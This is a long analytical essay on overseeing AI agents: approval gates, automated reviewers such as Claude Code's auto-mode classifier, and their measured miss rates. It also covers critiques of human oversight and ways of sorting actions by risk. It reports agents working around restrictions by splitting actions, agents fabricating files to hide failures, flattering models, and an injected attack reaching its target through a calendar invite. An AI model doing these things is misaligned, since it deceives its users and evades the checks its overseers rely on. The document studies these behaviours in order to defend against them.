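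Under the same principle, an agent's autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". A company would start by requiring many approvals and relax them as performance data showed the agent to be reliable. The principle has considerable standing, since more than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the report. But it appears in the companion report on agents, which mostly surveys what companies and governments already do or recommend. The companion report does not specify how much good performance is enough.

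A company needs a long track record to show that an agent rarely makes expensive mistakes. If an agent makes 300 payments without an error, a statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) puts the upper limit of its error rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes wrong would take 30,000 payments without an error, or 600 working days at 50 payments a day. By then the company will probably have changed the underlying model, and the old record may not apply to the new one. The record also has to come from similar actions, since thousands of correct $400 payments are little evidence of how the agent handles a forged invoice for $80,000. A track record can therefore justify fewer approvals for frequent, low-value actions, but rarely for large payments.

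### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer can examine every action, including those nobody would have time to watch. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model decides on actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, and its documentation now lists it as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan.

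Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three steps. The software first allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and anything covered by the user's narrow permission rules. It ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because these would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Second, it allows edits to files inside the project, since the programmer can inspect and undo them with version control. Third, it sends everything else to a classifier for review, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

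The classifier, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now Sonnet 5 by default, works in two stages. In the first, it gives only a yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, a second stage examines the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower and more expensive reasoning.

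Anthropic's default settings include more than twenty rules that block actions such as destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no basis to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. One of the security rules blocks an agent from changing its own permissions. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be raising its own payment limit. The classifier judges each action from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic wants it to judge the action itself and found that the explanations made the results worse. A finance controller might similarly judge a payment from the order and the invoice without first hearing from the person who wants it paid.

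Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' use | Benign actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

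The second stage can only release actions that the first has blocked, so it removes most of the false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions. The 17% figure is based on about nine misses out of 52, and with sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do worse on those.

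The value of the second stage depends on how much it costs to miss a dangerous action. Suppose that two of every 1,000 actions are dangerous. On average, the first stage alone would block about 85 benign actions and miss 0.13 dangerous ones, while both stages together would block four benign actions and miss 0.34 dangerous ones. The second stage therefore avoids about 81 false alarms but adds 0.21 misses, or about 390 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. If each false alarm costs a dollar's worth of time, the second stage is worth using only if a miss costs less than about $390. With these invented figures, a company would have little reason to prefer either setup for $400 payments, and should use the stricter first stage alone for anything much larger.

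### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent tried a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier accepted the request as consent, although the user had not mentioned overwriting anything.

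An agent could easily make a similar mistake with invoices. An employee writes "please get this supplier sorted out today", and the agent changes the supplier's bank details to match a recent email and pays the outstanding $80,000. The request is clearly urgent and about that supplier, but it doesn't authorise a new bank account, which the employee may not even know about. People make this mistake too, but a clerk who is unsure can walk over and ask the employee.

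Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to its current documentation, a user's message counts as consent only if it names both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch of the code that a force-push would overwrite. A general statement like "you can force-push" is not enough, and an approval covers one action unless the user clearly grants it as standing permission. Anthropic doesn't report how far this has reduced the 17%. A signed authorisation for a particular payee and amount would leave even less to interpretation.

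A user can also add restrictions in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. But Anthropic warns that the restriction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, and it recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

### When the decision passes to a person

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason, and the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. The agent therefore usually has to retry only once after a false alarm. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next action.

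Some runs have no user present, such as a job that starts automatically at night. In the original design, the software ended such a run when it reached either threshold. According to the current documentation, the software still blocks the action, but the agent continues with the rest of its work. The software also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a usable verdict, following the principle of denying by default.

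OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with limited access to files and the network, and must request approval to do anything outside it. When OpenAI's *Auto-review* is turned on, these requests go to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person, but the sandbox's limits stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that in internal use Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals, and that the software stops the run after repeated refusals.

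Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the two products with hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access and in 5.83% with its automated reviewer, which suggests that such a reviewer can help considerably. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so the test provides little evidence of what Anthropic's classifier adds. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, which could change the result.

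The AI safety company Apollo Research separately tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these rates are not estimates for ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would attempt unprompted.

### Whether this removes people from the cases that matter

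Critics can object that an automated reviewer removes the person from the cases where a person is most useful. Claude Code hands over to the user based on how often its classifier has blocked the agent, not on how much is at stake. The classifier passes the user only actions it has already blocked, so the user mostly corrects false alarms. If the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous action, the action runs without the user's knowledge, and the user can't correct the mistake.

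AWS's guidance partly avoids this by using automated review to filter out clear violations and sending ambiguous cases to people. But the automated review still has to identify which cases are ambiguous. In the pull request example, the classifier labelled a vague request as clear, so a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person would not have helped.

People have limited attention, and a company that constantly asks them for approval will not get careful review. Before auto mode existed, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and many of them had stopped reading closely. Anthropic later paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic sells the product that performed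 better and the testers, who were not working on their own projects, had less to lose than a finance controller does.

Users also seem to engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones. In newer data from Anthropic, they rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Some of this difference must come from taste, since a programmer can dislike a safe plan.

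Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, and a model graded them.

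The reply is a strong argument against approval by people who click through everything, but a much weaker one against careful approval of a few actions. Anthropic largely concedes this. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on.

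A company can let a classifier approve most actions and still require a person to approve specific ones. Claude Code has "ask" rules, which make it prompt the user before the actions they name, even in auto mode. The invoice company could set similar rules for payments above $10,000 and for changes to bank details. With three large invoices a day, the controller would have time to read each request, and no classifier could release the money in her place.

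The list will still miss some actions, such as paying a duplicate $900 invoice that falls under every cap. Asking a person about all of these would again produce too many requests, so an automated reviewer is probably the better choice. But Anthropic measured the error rates of such a reviewer on programming, and they may not carry over to invoices. The company would have to test the reviewer on its own past payments, including known frauds and mistakes, and a firm of 200 people is unlikely to have even 52 such cases.

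## The case that individual approvers are the wrong safeguard

If people decide only the exceptions, the finance controller still gets about three large payments a day, and the company still counts on her to refuse the bad ones. Some researchers doubt that people can do this reliably, and they worry that relying on it leads organisations to use systems they should have rejected. They would put the main safeguard earlier, by requiring an organisation to show that a system suits the task and that people can oversee it before the organisation uses it.

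In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) makes this argument about software that advises or decides for public bodies, such as programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment the software produces a particular decision. Approval gates rely on the same kind of judgment.

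### Whether people can do the job

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence supports none of the three approaches.

An organisation can get around the restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve them with a token click. Discretion is a more serious safeguard, but people often use it badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, regularly overrode software that recommended releasing defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. "Meaningful"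 involvement usually requires the person to understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. But in several experiments, explanations led people to trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it.

Not all the evidence supports this case. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. One promising method is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion.

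Green attributes the failures to organisations adopting software because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. This explanation fits a judge assessing a risk score, but it fits a finance controller less well. Her company probably bought the invoice agent because it is cheaper than a clerk, and she can check many of its proposals against facts. For example, she can phone a supplier on a number she already had to find out whether its bank details have changed. Green's argument is therefore weaker for payments than for predictions about people, if the controller has time to make the call.

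### How approval can make a bad system acceptable

Green also objects that a promise of human oversight ends arguments that should have continued. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about the program's accuracy and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate and fair in the first place.

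Something similar could happen at the invoice company. Suppose the directors would never let the agent change suppliers' bank details on its own, but agree once they hear that a clerk will approve each change. If nobody has checked whether the clerk can recognise a forged request, the directors have accepted the risk without knowing how much the clerk reduces it. The clerk may also take the blame for their decision.

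Even perfect oversight would not answer every objection. An overseer who corrected every false match by a police facial recognition system would make it more accurate, but some critics object to the surveillance itself. Green thinks reliable oversight would make such systems harder to oppose.

### Testing the oversight before using the system

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which a public body must justify a system in writing and win approval for it before using it. The justification starts with red lines, meaning uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the system was. If the system crosses none, the body considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. He counts a system as trustworthy if it has passed rigorous, open tests, with higher standards for higher stakes.

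| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy system** | People decide, and software helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy system** | Software decides mostly or entirely | People decide, and software helps only where research shows a benefit |

An agent that has tested well can match invoices to orders on its own. Deciding whether to pay a supplier who delivered late and disputes the penalty takes much more discretion, so a person should do it even if the agent is excellent.

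When people and software share a decision, the body would also have to show that the combination works. Developers would first run cheap experiments with members of the public to find out how people misuse the system, then test it with the professionals who will oversee it. After launch, the body would keep monitoring how those professionals use it. Green wants everyone to presume that oversight is ineffective until such tests show otherwise. He had found no policy that required these tests when he wrote.

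The invoice company could run a small version of this test. It could give the controller 200 payment requests in the format she will see at work, 20 of them forged, and count how many forgeries she approves and how many good payments she refuses. If she catches 18 of the 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, with 95% confidence. She would probably also be more alert than usual because she knows it is a test. A good result would prove little, but if she caught only five, the company would know not to rely on her approval alone.

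Green would then give the public, or a body that answers to it, the final decision. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A private company has no electorate, so it can't copy this step directly. The board or an outside auditor could review the report on the invoice agent, but neither represents the job applicants a recruitment agent might reject.

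### Designing for distrust

Johann Laux, who co-wrote the taxonomy of constitutive and corrective roles, builds on Green's proposal with an idea from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections, divide powers and let courts review officials because people in power may be incompetent or corrupt. Citizens have better reason to trust institutions that take these precautions. Laux wants organisations to take the same precautions with AI overseers, on the assumption that some will lack the necessary skill and others will have bad incentives.

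He derives six principles. Organisations should justify their oversight with evidence, rotate outside auditors, have groups make decisions, limit the power of each supervising body, let affected people appeal, and publish how the oversight works. The principles can conflict. For example, a new auditor is less likely than a long-serving one to protect the client, but also knows less about the client's system.

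Group decisions can guard against dishonesty or improve judgment, but Laux points out that improving judgment usually takes more than two people. Suppose each approver correctly judges 80% of good payments and 80% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If two approvers must both agree before a payment goes out, they let through only 4% of bad payments but also block 36% of good ones. Three approvers who decide by majority judge about 90% of each kind correctly. In practice the gain would be smaller, because colleagues who read the same misleading request tend to make the same mistake.

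Laux is more confident that his principles will improve incentives than competence. He developed them mainly for public institutions and says they cannot guarantee a risk-free system. Success is also harder to measure for some goals than for others. A company can count fraudulent payments, but people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The company that sells a recruitment agent can warn recruiters about the bias, for instance, but it doesn't decide how many applications each recruiter must review each day.

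### The experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment with human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether overseers correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to play applicants. To simulate job performance, each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. To simulate creditworthiness, each received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI model to predict who would score in the top 30%. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they favoured men and, less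 strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, and were about 85% accurate, compared with 92% for the generic models.

Next, 1,411 professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group decided alone, another saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's grades. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

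Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair model showed no preference for women but were still biased by nationality. Those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and their own stated preferences affected their choices equally in all three groups.

The overseers didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software even when it performs better, rather than to automation bias.

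People who mostly ignored the generic model still took on its bias. A small influence can change the overall result if it always pushes in the same direction. A recruiter who follows the model in only a few close cases will still hire fewer women if the model favours the man in most of them. Each of her choices may look reasonable by itself, so a colleague who reviewed them one at a time would probably miss the pattern. Someone has to compare results across many decisions to find it.

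Interviews with 13 participants suggest another reason overseers may not correct discrimination. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A company wants loyalty from the people who approve its payments, but that loyalty is a weaker safeguard when the harm falls on job applicants.

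The professionals in the experiment chose between strangers on the basis of six characteristics, with a few euros at stake. They did not approve or reject actions that an agent had prepared. The experiment is good evidence that people may fail to remove a bias from software's advice, but it shows little about whether a controller would notice a forged invoice. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), still calls human oversight "essential". It recommends adding outcome monitoring and guidelines on overrides, so that fairness doesn't depend on individual reviewers.

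### Whether approving makes people worse at it

An approver who passes the test before launch may not pass it two years later. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities the job requires.

The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As Mitchell and her co-authors summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on. Because the system handles the routine cases, operators are left with the rare and difficult ones, where intervention matters most and they are least prepared for it. Green cites the same paper for the view that overseeing automation can be "an impossible task".

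At the invoice company, the accounts clerk can spot strange invoices because she handled them by hand for years. She knows that one supplier always bills on the 1st and that another never charges for delivery. As the agent takes over, she stops learning such details, and what she knows goes out of date. Her successor may never learn them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) likewise argues that people keep the competence to oversee AI through practice, and that AI is now doing the work that gave them this practice.

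Mitchell and her co-authors cite studies that link sustained AI use to lost skills, less critical thinking and weaker vigilance. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. However, much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who approve an agent's actions. It also suggests that the damage comes mainly from no longer doing the work. A controller who approves three payments a day but still handles other invoices herself might lose very little.

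Some people expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan. This difference makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that users can't adapt.

### From weak approvals to worse agents

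Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a feedback loop that could make agents themselves harder to oversee. A tired overseer approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads well. The developer counts the approvals as evidence of success and uses them to train or evaluate the next version. Training then favours whatever gets approved easily, such as confident summaries and simplified plans, which make problems still harder for the overseer to notice. This can happen without any developer intending it, because approval is easier to measure than whether the action was right.

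Evidence supports several parts of the loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents by task completion and how often users disapprove. In one study that the paper cites, users preferred and trusted models that validated them more than other people would have. In another, agents that could not complete a task hid the failure, for example by fabricating files.

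The full loop remains a conjecture, which Mitchell and her co-authors call "potential". They don't cite a case in which careless approvals of agents' actions entered training and made a later model harder to oversee. They also warn that an agent could learn which problems its overseer tends to miss and limit its misconduct to those, but they don't report this as a finding. Developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. They think this makes human feedback a less dependable corrective, but it could also weaken the loop, because fewer human approvals would be used in training.

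A company could produce a similar effect without any training. An agent owner whose goal is to reduce rejections may keep rewriting the agent's instructions until its requests sound more convincing. The rejection rate would fall whether or not the payments had improved. To find out whether they had, someone would have to check a sample of approved payments against delivery records.

### What would replace the gate

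These arguments don't justify simply removing a company's approval gates, and Green himself rejects that conclusion. He wants an agency to keep a system out of decisions it would share with people unless the agency can show that those people can oversee it. A company that removed its approvers because of his criticism but kept the agent would have less protection than before.

Whether a weak approver is useful depends on what else the company does. Suppose one fraudulent $80,000 request arrives each year and the controller catches 30% of them. Her approval reduces the expected annual loss from $80,000 to $56,000. Phoning the supplier to confirm the account might catch 80% and reduce the loss to $16,000, and the two checks together would reduce it to $11,200 if their failures are independent. The controller's approval therefore helps when added to the phone call, but it does harm if the directors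 skip the call because they believe her approval is enough, the false sense of security Green warns about.

Institutions also rely on people to write Green's justification, design the test and decide whether the result is good enough. An agent owner whose project depends on a pass may choose forgeries that are easy to spot. Gaube and colleagues, including Laux, assign people to both systemic and real-time oversight. People who review a whole system have some advantages over a clerk with sixty requests in an afternoon, since they can take a week over a decision and look at thousands of payments together. But if they wrongly conclude that the agent is safe, the mistake affects every payment it makes.

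Mitchell and her co-authors want to keep human overseers and support them better. They propose that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, practise regularly without AI, and rotate, and that planted errors test whether they are still paying attention. They would also track warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a request open for two minutes before approving it. For the invoice company, the simplest proposal to adopt would be having the clerk process one day's invoices a week by hand. This would keep her knowledge of the suppliers current, but the company would give up about a fifth of the labour that the agent was supposed to save.

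## Whether actions can be sorted by risk before they happen

All three positions require someone to judge in advance how dangerous an action is, in order to decide what needs approval, what falls inside the limits or how strict Green's tests should be. The usual method is to sort actions into risk classes by how much harm they could do and how hard they are to undo, then give every action in a class the same oversight.

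### From risk factors to classes

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. A mistake has more impact if the agent works in a field that tolerates little error, can read sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or does things that are hard to reverse. Mistakes are more likely if the agent plans its own work, if the task is complex, or if the agent reads untrusted material such as web pages. Access to systems outside the organisation raises both impact and likelihood, because the agent can leak data through them and an attacker can use them to send it instructions.

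Reversibility often gets the most weight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes, defends and tests software, ranks it first among five criteria because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". The other four are how severe a mistake would be, how much time is available for review, whether anything independent of the model can check the result, and whether an adversary can influence what the model reads.

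In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose twelve classes of action, ordered mainly by reversibility. Reading records ranks lowest, followed by actions such as writing internal notes, contacting outsiders and moving money. Changing access rights and creating further agents rank above payments because they increase what an agent can do later.

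How reversible an action is depends partly on how a company arranges its work. Hsu and colleagues classify a completed payment as irreversible but a trade that someone can still cancel as partially reversible. Holding the invoice company's small payments until five o'clock would therefore move them into the partially reversible class. An action can also become less reversible. The clerk can undo a wrong invoice match in a minute, but only until the agent pays the invoice.

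One way for a company to combine the factors is to multiply the likelihood of a mistake by its cost. Suppose one in 50 of the $400 payments and one in 10,000 of the $80,000 payments are wrong. The expected loss is $8 per payment in both cases, but a single $80,000 loss could badly hurt a firm of 200 people that can absorb many $400 losses.

Another method rates an action by its most serious factor. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses this method to grade the harm done by agents under attack. An action that gives someone new access ranks above one that only reaches an outside party, which ranks above one that is only irreversible. This keeps a serious factor from being averaged away, but like IMDA's checkpoint for irreversible actions, it needs an exception for sums the company can afford to lose.

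### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

The most detailed example in IMDA's framework comes from Dayos, a Singapore-based company that automates office work. Dayos replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent that reads every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to place each type in one of three tiers.

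| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket with the user who raised it; no engineer takes part |
| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve |
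| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releasing software to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In tier 1, the agent proposes a solution, the user confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket is closed. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a designated reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Dayos considers this enough because every action in the tier is reversible, so errors can do no lasting damage. Dayos says it will reconsider some tier 3 actions once safeguards improve.

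The claim about lasting damage is doubtful for password resets. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can restore the account two weeks later but can't take back what the impostor has read. The line between tiers 1 and 3 is also unclear, since granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions. Dayos presumably separates routine from sensitive access, but it doesn't explain how.

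The third question is about whether oversight is practical, which is different from risk, because a dangerous action can still leave no time for review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that approval is not an option when a decision must be made faster than a competent person can review it. The company must then either let the system act without approval or not automate the action.

### How MSD sorts its agents

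The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, classifies whole agents instead of actions. It assigns each agent one of five levels of agency, based on factors such as what the agent may do, which data it can reach and how much people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review before launch, and those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels go to the specialists who oversee the company's systems architecture, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and will not enable the highest levels until that software is in place.

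MSD's method suits a company with many agents because it shows where to spend effort before launch. But it can't determine which actions need approval, because it would give the invoice agent a single level for both matching an invoice and changing a supplier's bank details. A company could use MSD's method to decide whether to launch an agent and Dayos's to decide what the agent may do alone.

Both cases are the companies' own accounts, without independent data on outcomes. Dayos reports that it retired the old helpdesk system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licensing costs. It doesn't report how many tickets the agent resolved wrongly or how many types of ticket turned out to be in the wrong tier.

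### Scoring the invoice agent's actions

The invoice company might score its six actions as follows.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Undoing it | Data and reach | Chance of error or deception | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an invoice to an order | A few minutes' work | Easy until the agent pays | Internal | Moderate | Low |
| Emailing a supplier | Usually small, but larger if it reveals confidential prices | Impossible | Leaves the company | Moderate | Medium |
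| Paying $400 | $400 | Difficult | Leaves the company | Low for a known supplier | Medium |
| Paying $80,000 | $80,000 | Difficult | Leaves the company | Low, but fraudsters will try | High |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | Easy until the next payment | Sensitive internal record | High, because requests arrive by email | High |
| Raising its own payment limit | The check on later payments | Easy until the agent uses the new limit | Internal | High, because the agent has no good reason to do it | Prohibited |

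The last two actions score high because of what they make possible later, which a general scheme can miss. For example, Hsu and colleagues classify updates to customer records as reversible internal writing, and a change of bank details looks much like such an update in a database.

The result also depends on which scheme a company uses. Under Dayos's rules, an agent may not take an action with high severity and limited reversibility, so a person would have to make the $80,000 payment from start to finish. A less strict company could let the agent prepare the payment and the controller release it, as in Dayos's tier 2.

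### When ordinary steps add up to harm

Suppose a company classifies changes to suppliers' bank details as routine record-keeping. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails new details on Monday, and the company's agent updates the record. On Thursday the agent pays the real supplier's $400 invoice into the fraudster's account. Each step looks ordinary because the update is easy to reverse and the payment is small, expected and matched to an order. Requiring approval for the change helps, but an approver who believes the email will allow it, and Thursday's payment will still look routine.

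An agent can also make a large payment without approval by splitting it into small ones. If it needs approval to pay $80,000 but not to pay $400, it can send 200 payments of $400. This could happen without a fraudster, because an agent may look for another way to finish a task after the software blocks its first attempt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked around restrictions in this way. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

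Rules attached to particular tools leave a similar gap. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence removed the agent's email tool, but the agent still reached the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark counted the attack as blocked because it checked only for an email. A company therefore has to classify actions by their effect rather than by tool.

Splitting the work among several agents can make the danger even harder to see. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that constructs a transaction and a third that submits it. None of them can do all three steps alone, so a company that scores each agent separately would miss what they can do together.

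### Rules that cover more than one action

The simplest remedy is a cumulative limit, such as the weekly cap per supplier suggested earlier. But a fraudster who controls many supplier accounts would face only the daily total of $5,000. If genuine small payments come to $4,000 a day, the fraudster could add two more each day and take the $80,000 in 100 working days. The daily total slows the loss, but someone still has to notice it. The company can tighten the supplier cap by counting payments per receiving bank account, in case several invented suppliers share one. The count also has to carry over between runs, or the agent gets a new allowance each time it starts.

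A company can also write rules that link actions. For example, the software could require approval for every payment to a supplier, whatever the amount, in the 30 days after the supplier's bank details change. It would have to take the date of the change from the supplier's record, because a clerk or an earlier run of the agent may have made it. If ten suppliers change banks in a month and each sends two invoices, the rule adds 20 approvals, which seems reasonable.

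Linking rules are difficult to write because someone has to think of each dangerous combination. Six actions make 30 ordered pairs, which the controller and the security officer could go through in an afternoon. An agent with 40 actions has 1,560 pairs, and some frauds take three steps or more.

Reviewing a whole plan removes the need to list the combinations, because the approver sees the new bank account and the payment together. It works only if both steps are in the same plan, and here they are three days apart. Automated monitoring of a whole session has the same limit, because a monitor that covers only Thursday's session would miss Monday's email. OpenAI built a monitor that follows everything its long-running model does in a session and can pause the model and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions,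 and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

There is also some evidence that AI reviewers underrate the risk of a sequence of actions even when they can see every step. Owiredu-Ashley asked three language models to grade records of agents' actions. Their grades mostly agreed with a rule-based score, but they graded every chain of escalating harm as though only its worst step had happened. The study was small and contained few such chains, so it is a reason to test a reviewer on sequences but doesn't prove that all reviewers fail. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) instead uses the risk built up over earlier steps to influence the model's choice of the next one. This might reduce bad proposals, but the company would still need a limit that holds if the model chooses badly.

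### When the context changes

The same action can belong in different risk classes depending on the circumstances. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect this by changing one risk factor at a time in existing scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. Video-editing software is running in the original version, and an intensive care monitor is running in the altered version.

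The 20 models the researchers tested often failed to adjust. When the researchers removed the chance to check an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases that models had handled safely became unsafe. AI judges assessed safety, though the researchers checked their assessments against human ones. The result suggests that a company shouldn't rely on an agent to become more careful when people stop checking its work.

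The company therefore needs to decide for itself which changes require it to classify its actions again. Hsu and colleagues want each assessment of an agent to list the changes that would cancel it, such as a new area of work, a more consequential type of action, the loss of an important control, or a new model that could behave differently. For example, the invoice company would rescore its actions if it began paying foreign suppliers, because recovering money from abroad is harder.

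Some triggers apply to a single payment. If the security officer learns that someone has broken into a supplier's email account, a $400 payment to that supplier should require a person's approval until the supplier has confirmed its details by phone.

### When people disagree about the risk

People can know the same facts about an action and still disagree about how risky it is. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found only moderate agreement among reviewers about which coding actions were risky (0.52, where 1 is perfect), although the reviewers were AI personas, not people.

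Some disagreements are about facts, such as how often suppliers' emails are forged, and a company can settle those by checking its records. Others are about how much risk to accept. The budget holder and the controller may agree that one $2,000 payment in 500 goes wrong, an average loss of $4 per payment, but disagree about whether avoiding that loss is worth a day's delay. More data won't resolve that, so someone with authority has to choose.

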